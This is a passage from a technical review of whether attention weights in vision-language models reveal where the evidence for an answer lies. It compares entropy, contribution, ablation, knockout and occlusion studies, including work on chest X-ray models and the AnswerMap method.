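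This result is consistent with the near-zero correlation for entropy, because entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not where it falls. Two maps can be equally concentrated, one on the relevant object and the other on something else, and the model may answer correctly only in the first case.

Xi and colleagues' measure, however, records how image patches attend to one another and leaves out attention from the question and answer tokens. Because the image comes before the question in the paper's token order, these links between patches would be the same whatever the user asked. Only the choice of which patches count as relevant depends on the question. The measure therefore isn't a belief about the answer's location. At most, it resembles a prior, in that the model may answer better about objects that stood out before it processed the question.

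Object size could also explain the gap. If links connected patches at random, an object covering 6.8% of the image would be involved in 13.1% of them, and one covering 2.1% in 4.2%. Large objects are usually easier to recognise, so the model would get more of those questions right. An object that isn't in the picture has no box, so its share would be zero by definition. A fair comparison would need objects that are present and equally large in both groups.

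*Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for location because it measured attention as the model answered. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 how pairs of objects in simple pictures were positioned, such as whether a cup was on or under a table. An object detector drew boxes around both objects, and the researchers calculated how closely the attention map overlapped with the boxes. In the middle layers, especially layers 17 and 18, this overlap predicted well whether the answer was right. It predicted poorly in the first layers, although the image received the most attention there.

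Wrong answers often came with too little attention to the right object or with attention to an irrelevant one. This pattern fits the posterior reading better than the entropy results do, but Liu and colleagues found that models often attend to the evidence even when they answer wrongly. A model may find a small label and still have trouble reading it, while a question about the relation between two large objects is easy once the model has located both.

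### Total attention and hallucination

A model's uncertainty might also show up as less attention to the whole image, which rescaled heatmaps hide. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in hallucinations, where a model's answer contradicts the image. In its main example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes" when asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. Total attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong word.

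The researchers then examined wrong answers to yes-or-no questions from part of MME. They got a provisional answer from each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's hidden state. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the right answer in only 7.7% of these cases. Strong attention to the image therefore does not protect against hallucination.

They propose a different measure, Laplacian energy, which is high when neighbouring patches get very different weights. Suppose two patches in a row of six each have a weight of 0.5. If they are adjacent, the Laplacian energy is 1.00. If two empty patches separate them, it is 1.73. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so Laplacian energy measures fragmentation that entropy doesn't capture.

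The layer with the lowest Laplacian energy gave the right answer in 43% of the same cases. Cao and colleagues conclude that the correct answer briefly reappears there before later layers override it. But random yes-or-no answers would be right half the time, even though every final answer in these cases was wrong. The 43% could come from a layer where the answer is still undetermined, and the 7.7% from one where the wrong answer is already fixed. Laplacian energy also doubles if all the attention weights on the image double, so it doesn't measure fragmentation alone.

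Cao and colleagues use the measure to reduce hallucination. They find the layer with the highest energy and subtract part of its predictions from the final output. On CHAIR, which checks image descriptions for objects that aren't there, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's average hallucination score from 32.7 to 26.2. Selecting the layer by attention entropy instead gave 28.8, barely better than the 29.0 from using layer 20 every time. Selecting it by total attention gave 30.4.

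### Changing the spread to match confidence

Chen, Zhu and colleagues developed AdaptVis, a method that sharpens attention when the model has high confidence (the probability of the generated answer) and flattens it when confidence is low. AdaptVis multiplies the last input token's attention scores for all image tokens by a number α before the softmax, in every head and layer.

In the four-region example, setting α = 2 is equivalent to squaring the weights and rescaling them, which raises the car's weight to 0.96 and lowers the entropy from 1.15 to 0.28 bits. Setting α = 0.5 lowers the car's weight to 0.51 and raises the entropy to 1.76 bits. In a full model, α also changes how much attention the image gets compared with the text, but just adding the same constant to all the image scores didn't improve LLaVA-1.5's answers.

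The table compares the original accuracy with the accuracy under a single α for each dataset and under AdaptVis, which chooses between two values.

| Model and images | Original | Single α | AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, one large and one small object | 60.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, two small objects | 73.1 | 75.2 | 83.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, two objects in real photographs (Visual Genome) | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
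| LLaVA-1.6, one large and one small object | 48.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, two small objects | 63.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, one object in real photographs (Visual Genome) | 31.6 | 38.2 | 35.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 50 points comes from LLaVA-1.6 on the simple pictures with a large and a small object. A single α achieves nearly all of that gain, so choosing α by confidence adds little. With LLaVA-1.5 on the same pictures, however, it adds another 20 points.

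The improvement from flattening suggests that attention was too concentrated when the model's confidence was low, and the improvement from sharpening suggests that it was too diffuse in some cases where the model was confident. If entropy already expressed the model's doubt, one would expect attention to be diffuse already whenever confidence was low. Engineers use the same operation, called temperature scaling, to recalibrate classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme or too cautious.

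AdaptVis doesn't show that the adjusted weights are calibrated, though. Chen and colleagues chose α and the confidence threshold by their effect on answers in a validation set, not by how often the favoured region held the evidence. The best values also varied with the data and the prompt. Confidence may have served mainly to identify the type of question. LLaVA-1.5 was more confident and more accurate when the right answer was "left" or "right" than when it was "on" or "under". Sharpening attention helped when the answer was "left" or "right", and flattening it helped when the answer was "on" or "under". In Mann and colleagues' study, where all the POPE questions had the same form, the probability of the answer predicted correctness only slightly better than chance.

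## Intervention on the model: changing or blocking attention weights

AdaptVis changed a model's attention to improve its answers. Researchers can also change attention to test the fourth prediction of the posterior reading, that the answer depends on the regions with the highest weights. The first such tests were on text models, and their results started a dispute about what attention weights explain.

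### The 2019 dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied small networks for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In these networks, a recurrent encoder processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (how sensitive the prediction is to the word) and the change in the prediction when they removed the word. On film reviews, with a recurrent encoder, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with removal. These two measures generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between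 attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65. The recurrent encoder mixes information between words, so a weight on one word's vector may be a weight on the meaning of another.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", with practically the same prediction. They concluded that one can't say the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste". The hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those records probably reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words did change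 the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the final layer. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though the models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

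Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one at a time, starting with the highest, until the model's decision changed. They then repeated this in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, the two orders did about equally well. They describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

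Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace with two objections. The first is that attention weights can't be varied freely, because a trained part of the network computes them and the other parts have adapted to it. Jain and Wallace invented new weights for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. The second is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, but the prediction is a single number. A set of 179 weights has to satisfy only two equations to leave that number unchanged, one for the prediction and one for the sum of the weights, so we should expect many alternatives.

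Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention was useful in these tasks. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They argue that the news dataset can't settle the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the model doesn't need attention there.

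Next, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights from another source. If attention weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
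| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. Because such models exist, the first objection only partly defends attention. On long film reviews, one matched the original model's accuracy with substantially different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace found. But the table shows that the alternative weights were usually much worse guides to which words matter.

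Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is convincing about the freely chosen weights, but they accept that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance. Their reply is weaker against Serrano and Smith, who compared two rankings under the same kind of removal, so any damage from unnatural weights would affect both rankings.

The second objection helps those who use attention as an explanation more than those who read it as a posterior. A decision can have several acceptable explanations, but a given prior, likelihood and evidence determine only one posterior. Even so, finding other weights with the same output doesn't refute the posterior reading, because the original weights could be the right posterior and the alternatives wrong ones that happen to produce the same answer. The experiments do show that one often can't tell from the output which weights are right.

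This ambiguity also occurs in transformers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proved that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights if there are more tokens than the value vectors have independent directions. With 576 image tokens and 128-component value vectors, the weights could change in at least 576 − 128 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this ignores how the model produces the weights. Queries and keys of limited size can't generate every set of weights, so there are fewer alternatives in practice. This objection is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's first one.

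*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention as explanation is mistaken. They isolate the components of the attention matrix that affect the output and report that these have a causal role in predictions.

### Why a larger weight can contribute less

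A head passes the weighted sum of the value vectors through a learned matrix, the output projection. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out that one can apply this projection to each value vector first. The head's output is then the sum of the transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so one can measure the size of each token's contribution.

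Suppose a head reads from only two regions, a car and a sign:

| Region | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 |
| Sign | 0.20 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 |

The car has four times the sign's weight, but the sign's contribution is two and a half times as long. The direction of a contribution also matters. If only the first component makes the answer "red" more probable, the sign adds 0.60 to that component and the car adds 0.24. If the sign's vector were (0, 5), its contribution would be just as long but would not make "red" more probable.

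Even the contribution doesn't determine the effect on the answer. Another head could add (−0.60, −0.80) and cancel the sign's contribution. The residual stream may already contain the sign's colour from an earlier layer, in which case removing this head would change nothing. Later layers can also amplify the result or make no use of it.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured such contributions in BERT, an early transformer for text. The tokens that separate passages had large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave them more weight tended to give them shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, matching words by the lengths of the contributions was also more accurate than matching them by the weights.

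*Contribution Weights* (2026) calculates a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to the head's output, and the alignment between the two. In the example, the product is 0.29 for the car and 0.71 for the sign. These shares sum to one, as the attention weights do, but they favour the sign instead of the car. A share is negative when the token's vector points against the output. In VLMs, *Focus Matters* (2026) found that the quarter of image tokens with the least attention had more influence on the attention output than expected from their small weights, though they didn't dominate it.

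### Evidence against an answer

Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight can't show whether a region counts for or against the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the input with the highest weight suppresses the answer. They removed that input and counted a violation if the probability of the model's original answer rose. They ran the test with three ways of removing an input and averaged the results.

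On VQA 2.0, the violation rate for raw attention weights was 40%. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which is negative if more attention to the region would make the answer less probable, reduced the rate to 6%. Raw attention did worse in VisualBERT and LXMERT, two early transformers for visual question answering. Its violation rate there, averaged over two datasets, was 45%, barely better than the 47% for random scores.

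The missing sign explains only part of this. On VQA 2.0, multiplying the weights by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate from 40% to 27%, but multiplying them by only its size, which gives no information about direction, reduced it to 25%. So the gradient also helps by picking out a different region. In the two transformers, the rank correlation between raw attention and the size of a region's effect was 0.36, compared with zero for random scores. A high weight was therefore some evidence that a region mattered, but almost no evidence about whether it supported the answer.

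Even a correct posterior could fail this test. In the earlier car and van example, the car had a weight of 0.50 before the answer, and averaging the predictions gave "red" a probability of 0.325. Removing the car and rescaling the other weights raises this probability to 0.55, because the car looks blue. That counts as a violation, although 0.50 may have been the right probability that the question was about the car. The test is therefore strong evidence against using raw weights to explain why a model gave its answer, but weaker evidence against reading them as beliefs held before the answer.

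### Which heads carry information from the image

Current VLMs have many layers and heads, so researchers usually switch off whole heads instead of editing single weights. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* did this in ten VLMs with one simple task, naming the main object in a photograph. To stop a head from passing on image information, the researchers replaced its keys and values for the image tokens with averages.

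When the researchers switched off one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated. They therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from which heads were still working. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution to the score. The regression explained more than 77% of the variation in every model.

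How much a head attended to the image did not predict how much it contributed. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but were unimportant. Keeping most of the original score also took more heads when the researchers chose them by attention than by coefficient. This is a problem for heatmaps that average raw weights over all heads, because heads that contribute nothing to the answer may dominate the average. It doesn't directly contradict the posterior reading, since a head's total attention to the image isn't a belief about where in the image the evidence lies.

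Attention was a better predictor when the researchers compared image tokens. They switched off groups of tokens in the same way, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B a token's attention weight had a correlation of 0.70 with its contribution, which is high but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The attention map gave more weight to heads that the researchers had already found to be important, so an ordinary average might do worse. Many tokens with high attention turned out to be unnecessary, and a few of the necessary ones were in the background.

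### Routes that a model needs and routes that it uses

A heatmap may show the attention of a different token from the one that reads the relevant information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank et al., 2026) compares two routes in Qwen3-VL-4B. Information can move from the image tokens directly to the final token of the prompt, or it can go through the question's tokens first.

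The researchers blocked a route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, a method called attention knockout. The table gives the change in accuracy on natural images in percentage points.

| Task | Final token can't read the image | Question can't read the image | Final token can't read the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relating two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
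| Locating one object | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The first column suggests that the final token's attention to the image hardly matters, but a second method, patching, gave a different result for object recognition. While the model processed one image, patching replaced the internal vectors of the question's tokens with those from a second image that had a different correct answer to the same question. In object recognition, the answer still matched the first image in 97% of cases, so the final token must have been using information directly from the image. For relations between objects, the answer matched the second image in 91% of cases.

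In object recognition, the model normally uses the direct route but can work without it, because the question tokens also hold the information. When the researchers replaced the image with noise and inserted the question-token vectors computed with the original image, the model still named the object correctly in 82% of cases.

The study shows that blocking attention can miss a real dependence. Even if the final token's attention correctly favoured the car and the model used that attention, blocking it might leave the answer unchanged. The study compared routes rather than weights of different sizes, so it doesn't directly show whether the size of a weight predicts its effect.

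The route the model used also varied with the prompt and the images. Adding a list of possible answers made the model rely more on the question's tokens when recognising objects. When locating an object, it used the direct route for simple coloured shapes and mostly the indirect one for natural photographs. A heatmap from the final token could therefore include the relevant step for one prompt but not for another. Attention that isn't necessary can still affect answers, as the AdaptVis results for the last input token showed.

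### Random heads as a control

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) tested whether the heads that attend most to the image matter most. They ranked PaliGemma-3B's heads by average attention to image tokens, switched off the top-ranked ones, and had another VLM judge the outputs.

| Heads switched off | Captions judged correct (%) | Answers judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
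| None | 83 | 68 |
| 5 | 81 | 72 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |
| 20 | 66 | 68 |

Captions got worse as the researchers switched off more heads, but answers to questions did not. They call this causal evidence that the heads matter. The caption results partly support that, but the study doesn't report what happens after switching off 20 random heads, which might have harmed the captions as much. So it can't show that the size of a head's attention predicted the effect of switching it off.

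Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, included such controls. They selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they gave to the region named in a prompt. Varying the type of prompt, the images, and whether attention was measured from the last prompt token, the question's tokens or the answer's tokens gave 12 sets of 100 heads. The control sets contained random heads, with the same number in each layer.

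To test whether a set of attention heads was necessary, researchers stopped those heads from attending to any of the image while the model answered a question about what it showed, with four possible answers. Each set's score was the fall in the probability of the right answer, minus the fall for an unrelated photograph. The two sets chosen by their attention from the question's tokens, with prompts such as "Find the truck", scored 0.116 and 0.126. These scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets, which was about zero.

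The 100 heads with the most attention to the image as a whole scored −0.002. Heads chosen by attention from the last prompt token also scored about zero, including those chosen by Gandikota and Bau's criterion for gaze heads. Attention size therefore predicted which heads were necessary only when it was measured from the right tokens to the relevant region.

In a more specific test, Kadir and Sonntag used a grid of four pictures and blocked a set of heads from attending to the picture that held the answer, then to one that didn't. For all eight sets chosen from the question's or answer's tokens, hiding the right picture lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding the wrong one. For the four last-token sets, the difference was at most 0.007. This is some of the best evidence that what certain heads read from a region matters for the answer. But Salazar and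 colleagues' results suggest caution about the last-token sets, since the model may use those heads and switch to another route when they are blocked. On Qwen3.5-9B, a last-token set scored 0.223 in the test that blocks the whole image, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

Kadir and Sonntag also steered the heads, forcing them to attend to one picture in the grid. They measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer between steering towards the right picture and steering towards a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads produced a significantly larger difference than its random controls. The difference for single random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with one random set could make almost any selection look good or bad. Gandikota and Bau had found that answers followed the steered panel of a comic strip in 83.1% of cases, but they compared their gaze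 heads with only one random set.

Steering at this strength moves practically all of the heads' attention to the chosen picture, including the share that normally goes to the text, so these heads can no longer take in information from the question. In a small trial with weaker steering, several of the selected sets did seem to differ from random ones.

Weaker steering could also test the posterior reading quantitatively. In the car and van example, "red" has a probability of 0.8 given the van and 0.1 given the car. If the model averaged its predictions over regions, moving 0.10 of the weight from the car to the van should raise the probability of "red" by 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07. Moving the same weight between two regions that support the same answer should not change the prediction.

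## Intervention on the image: hiding regions and asking about them one at a time

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and hide parts of the image to test whether the model's answers depend on the regions with the highest attention weights. The published results disagree. On chest X-rays, attention was almost unrelated to which patches affected the answer, but in a model with a specially trained attention module, hiding the attended regions lowered accuracy by 47 points.

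### What a deletion test measures

Besides counting changed answers, a deletion test can hide regions one after another, from highest weight to lowest, and track how fast the probability of the original answer falls. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly.

Hiding any part of an image can change an answer, so a result without a control, such as Mann and colleagues' patch masking, is hard to interpret. The choice of control also matters. In *AnswerMap*'s experiments on TextVQA, hiding the eighth of the image with the most attention changed 18.8% of correct answers. Hiding a random eighth changed 8.2%, but only 3.3% if the random region avoided everything that any of the tested maps had marked. Hiding the region with the most attention therefore changed 2.3 times as many answers as the first control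 and 5.7 times as many as the second.

Hiding random regions can be too weak a control, because those regions often contain nothing but wall or sky. *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a control that hides the most detailed parts of the image first, whatever the question.

Deletion could also test whether the weights are calibrated, not just whether they rank the regions correctly. Suppose each question depends on exactly one region, and the model guesses correctly 25% of the time when that region is hidden. If the weights are calibrated, hiding regions with a weight of 0.76 should turn 0.76 × 0.75 = 57% of correct answers into wrong ones, and hiding regions with a weight of 0.10 should turn 7.5% into wrong ones.

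In practice, the evidence often appears in more than one place, and this redundancy hides its importance. For the red car and its reflection in a shop window, the probabilities might be:

| Hidden region | Probability of "red" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| Car | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Reflection | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If two regions each contain enough evidence for the answer, hiding them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. An answer can also stay the same because the model guesses it from the question. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) masked or swapped the regions that questions were about, and the answers often stayed the same even though the models' internal support for them weakened. Measuring probabilities can detect this weakening, which is missed by counting changed answers.

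Partly blanked images are also unlike the images the model saw in training. A grey square over the car might make the model answer "grey", which would count as a changed answer even though the square itself had supplied the evidence for it. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with a different fill. On TextVQA, replacing grey with blur hardly altered *AnswerMap*'s results. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) object that such pixel-level changes are too coarse to show how a model uses meaning, and they edit the content of the image instead. Repainting the car blue, for example, would keep the photograph natural and let researchers predict the new answer, "blue".

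### Hiding 256 patches of a chest X-ray

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention maps show what medical VLMs rely on. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. Their main model, MedGemma-4B, represents each X-ray as a 16×16 grid of image tokens. They covered each of the 256 patches with grey in turn, reran the model, and recorded how much its preference for its original answer fell.

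This produced a causal map of the patches that mattered. They calculated its rank correlation with the attention map, which was the last text token's attention averaged over all heads in layers 10 to 20. The table gives the results on PadChest, a set of X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around the findings. Two of the models in the table are versions of MedGemma trained further to answer reworded questions consistently.

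| Model | Correlation of attention with causal importance | Attention inside the boxes | Causal importance inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The confidence intervals all exclude zero, but the correlations are small. A correlation of −0.098 means that a patch's attention rank accounts for about 1% of the variation in its importance rank. For base MedGemma, the result mainly shows that attention barely predicts which patches matter, rather than that the model systematically ignores what it attends to.

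Small patches and attention sinks could both have lowered the correlations. A single patch covers only 0.4% of the image, and an enlarged heart spans many patches, so hiding one leaves nearly all the evidence in place. The resulting noise in the causal map would pull a true positive correlation towards zero but wouldn't make it negative. Attention sinks could make it negative. On a grid of 256 patches, three sinks with no effect on the answer could lower the correlation by up to 0.07. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL on an 8×8 grid to save memory, and there three sinks could lower it by up to 0.27, more than enough to explain the model's correlation of −0.117.

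Sinks can't explain everything, though. In the table's correlations, a patch is treated as unimportant if hiding it makes the model more confident. That makes the comparison unfair, because attention doesn't indicate whether a region counts for or against an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan also calculated the correlations using the size of each change regardless of its direction, and those for the three MedGemma versions became more negative, between −0.20 and −0.26. Attention rollout, attention multiplied by gradients, and integrated gradients (a method that doesn't use attention) gave similar results.

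LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but this is little reason to trust its attention map. The model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, so its causal map consists of tiny changes, and a rank correlation gives these as much influence as large ones.

Attention was also a poor guide to where the findings were. In base MedGemma, the most attended patches overlapped less with the boxes around the true findings than with boxes of the same kind that were shifted or placed at random. A good posterior over the location of the evidence should have favoured the true boxes, even if the model then failed to use them.

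### How strong are the controls?

To check that their measures could detect a good map, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied them to two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and compared them with radiologists' outlines of the findings in the CheXlocalize dataset. Both classifiers' maps matched the correct outlines significantly better than shuffled outlines on every measure.

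This shows that the measures can detect localisation, but the contrast between the classifiers and the VLMs is less sharp than the paper suggests. The paper stresses that no VLM map put more than 22% of its weight inside the outlines, yet one of the classifiers' maps put only 20.9% there. That map peaked inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, less often than the attention of the fully tuned MedGemma (42.9%). The contrast is clear for the base MedGemma (7.2%), LLaVA-RAD (0.2%) and Qwen3-VL (0%).

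The classifiers are also a control only for localisation, because the researchers don't report how the classifiers' maps correlate with the effects of hiding single patches. We therefore don't know what a good map would score on that test. In an insertion test on one classifier, the probability averaged 0.690 with the classifier's own map and 0.666 with a random order, so even a map that passes can have a small advantage.

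On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were weakly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06, so the sign of the correlation depends on the dataset. Both datasets suggest that MedGemma's averaged attention is a poor guide to what its answers depend on, but the VinDr-CXR result is evidence against a general rule that attended patches matter less.

Hiding parts of an image can show that a model depends on the right region even when researchers can't inspect its attention. For CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays, they compared hiding the region radiologists had boxed with hiding a random region of equal size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed region reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.57 more than hiding the random region did with a grey fill, and by 0.69 more with blur. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.04, and its confidence interval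 included zero.

In a similar test outside medicine, *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) compared two possible predictors of how much a VLM uses each part of an image: attention and the amount of pixel detail the model retained. Attention was the better predictor, but still a weak one.

### Showing the model one band at a time

*AnswerMap* makes a map from a model's answers instead of its attention. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows the model each band alone, asking whether the content of the user's query is present. If z_yes and z_no are the model's scores for the two answers, the probability of "yes" is

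p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Each cell of the 8×8 map is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column. Computing the map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for the usual occlusion method, which runs the full image once and then hides each of the 64 cells in turn. AnswerMap needs only output probabilities, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol, whose attention weights outsiders can't see.

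The researchers first tested whether the map matches where the model points. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B for the coordinates of a described object, then calculated the AUC, the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. On RefCOCOg, a set of described objects in photographs, a version that multiplies a three-band map by a five-band map scored 0.85, and the standard eight-band version scored 0.82. Occlusion scored 0.65, and attention scored 0.38, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance.

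The score of 0.38 probably understates how well attention can perform. It comes from layer 15, which the researchers selected as the best layer for attention, but the last layer scored 0.46 on the same measure. They attribute the low scores to attention sinks, but three sinks in a map of 200 cells could lower the AUC by at most 1.5 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the best layer scored 0.63. Selecting individual heads separately for each image gave results no better than noise, but the researchers didn't test the calibrated selection that Kang and colleagues had used to locate most objects.

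The second test hides the eight highest-valued cells of each map, which cover one eighth of the image. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers that changed.

| Map that chose the hidden cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, selected layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
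| Random region | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Attention did clearly better than chance on TextVQA but slightly worse than chance on GQA. AnswerMap did best, though its lead over occlusion was small, and less than one percentage point in the three other models tested on TextVQA. Its main advantage over occlusion in this test is therefore that it needs only a quarter as many runs.

Weighting attention by gradients roughly doubled its effect on TextVQA and increased it more than fivefold on GQA. Because the gradient depends on the answer, this fits the earlier evidence that raw attention weights don't capture how a region affects the answer.

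### Does AnswerMap show a belief?

*AnswerMap* presents its map as "the model's belief about where the query is" and calls the probabilities of "yes" posteriors. But each is the probability the model gives to an answer about one band, and multiplying them doesn't produce a posterior over regions.

Suppose the image has only two rows and two columns. The table shows what the method would give for three photographs.

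| Photograph | "Yes" for top, bottom | "Yes" for left, right | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car, bottom left | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Two cars, top left and bottom right | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| No car | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

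The totals show that the values aren't a distribution over regions. If they were divided by their total, every cell in the two-car case would get 0.25, including the two empty ones, whereas a posterior over which car the user means should put 0.5 on each car. The paper acknowledges that when there are two objects, the map also highlights the empty cells where their rows and columns cross.

Multiplication also counts the same uncertainty twice. If a distant shape could be a kite or a bird, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 for both the row and the column. The map then shows 0.36, although the probability that the shape is a kite is still 0.6.

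Each probability is also the model's judgement of whether a band on its own is enough to recognise something, whereas a posterior is the probability that a region holds the evidence, given the whole image. If someone asks whether a ball is to the left of a water dispenser, there may be no single band that shows both objects. The result also depends on the width of the bands. Agreement with the model's pointing was highest with six bands in each direction and almost disappeared with 40, because thin strips cut objects into unrecognisable pieces.

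The pointing test can't show whether the map is a belief either. The paper treats the model's point as a sample from its belief, but it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to the user meaning the left car and 0.4 to the right car, it might still point to the left car every time. Sampling many points and comparing their frequencies with the map would be a better test.

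Still, the sizes of AnswerMap's values are informative. When TextVQA questions were grouped into thirds by the highest value in the map, hiding the marked region changed 64% of correct answers in the top third and 44% in the bottom third. This tests more than ranking, but it doesn't show calibration. On POPE, the highest value also separated correct claims that an object was present from hallucinated ones, with an AUC of 0.83.

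When the researchers hid the map's top region, 70% of the hallucinated "yes" answers changed, compared with 11% when they hid a random region. Many false answers therefore seem to depend on a particular place in the image, perhaps one that contains something similar to the hallucinated object. This seems to conflict with the researchers' interpretation of the POPE result, which is that a hallucinated object has no place in the image.

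In Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM, the centre of AnswerMap's values fell inside the described object in 58% of cases, while the model's own pointing succeeded in 47%. The paper concludes that the model's belief is intact but that the model expresses it badly. That is plausible, because the coordinates the model gave when pointing were unreadable in 30% of cases, which counted as failures. Readable coordinates were right about two thirds of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the map is more accurate than the model's pointing.

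### Attention that training has tied to the answer

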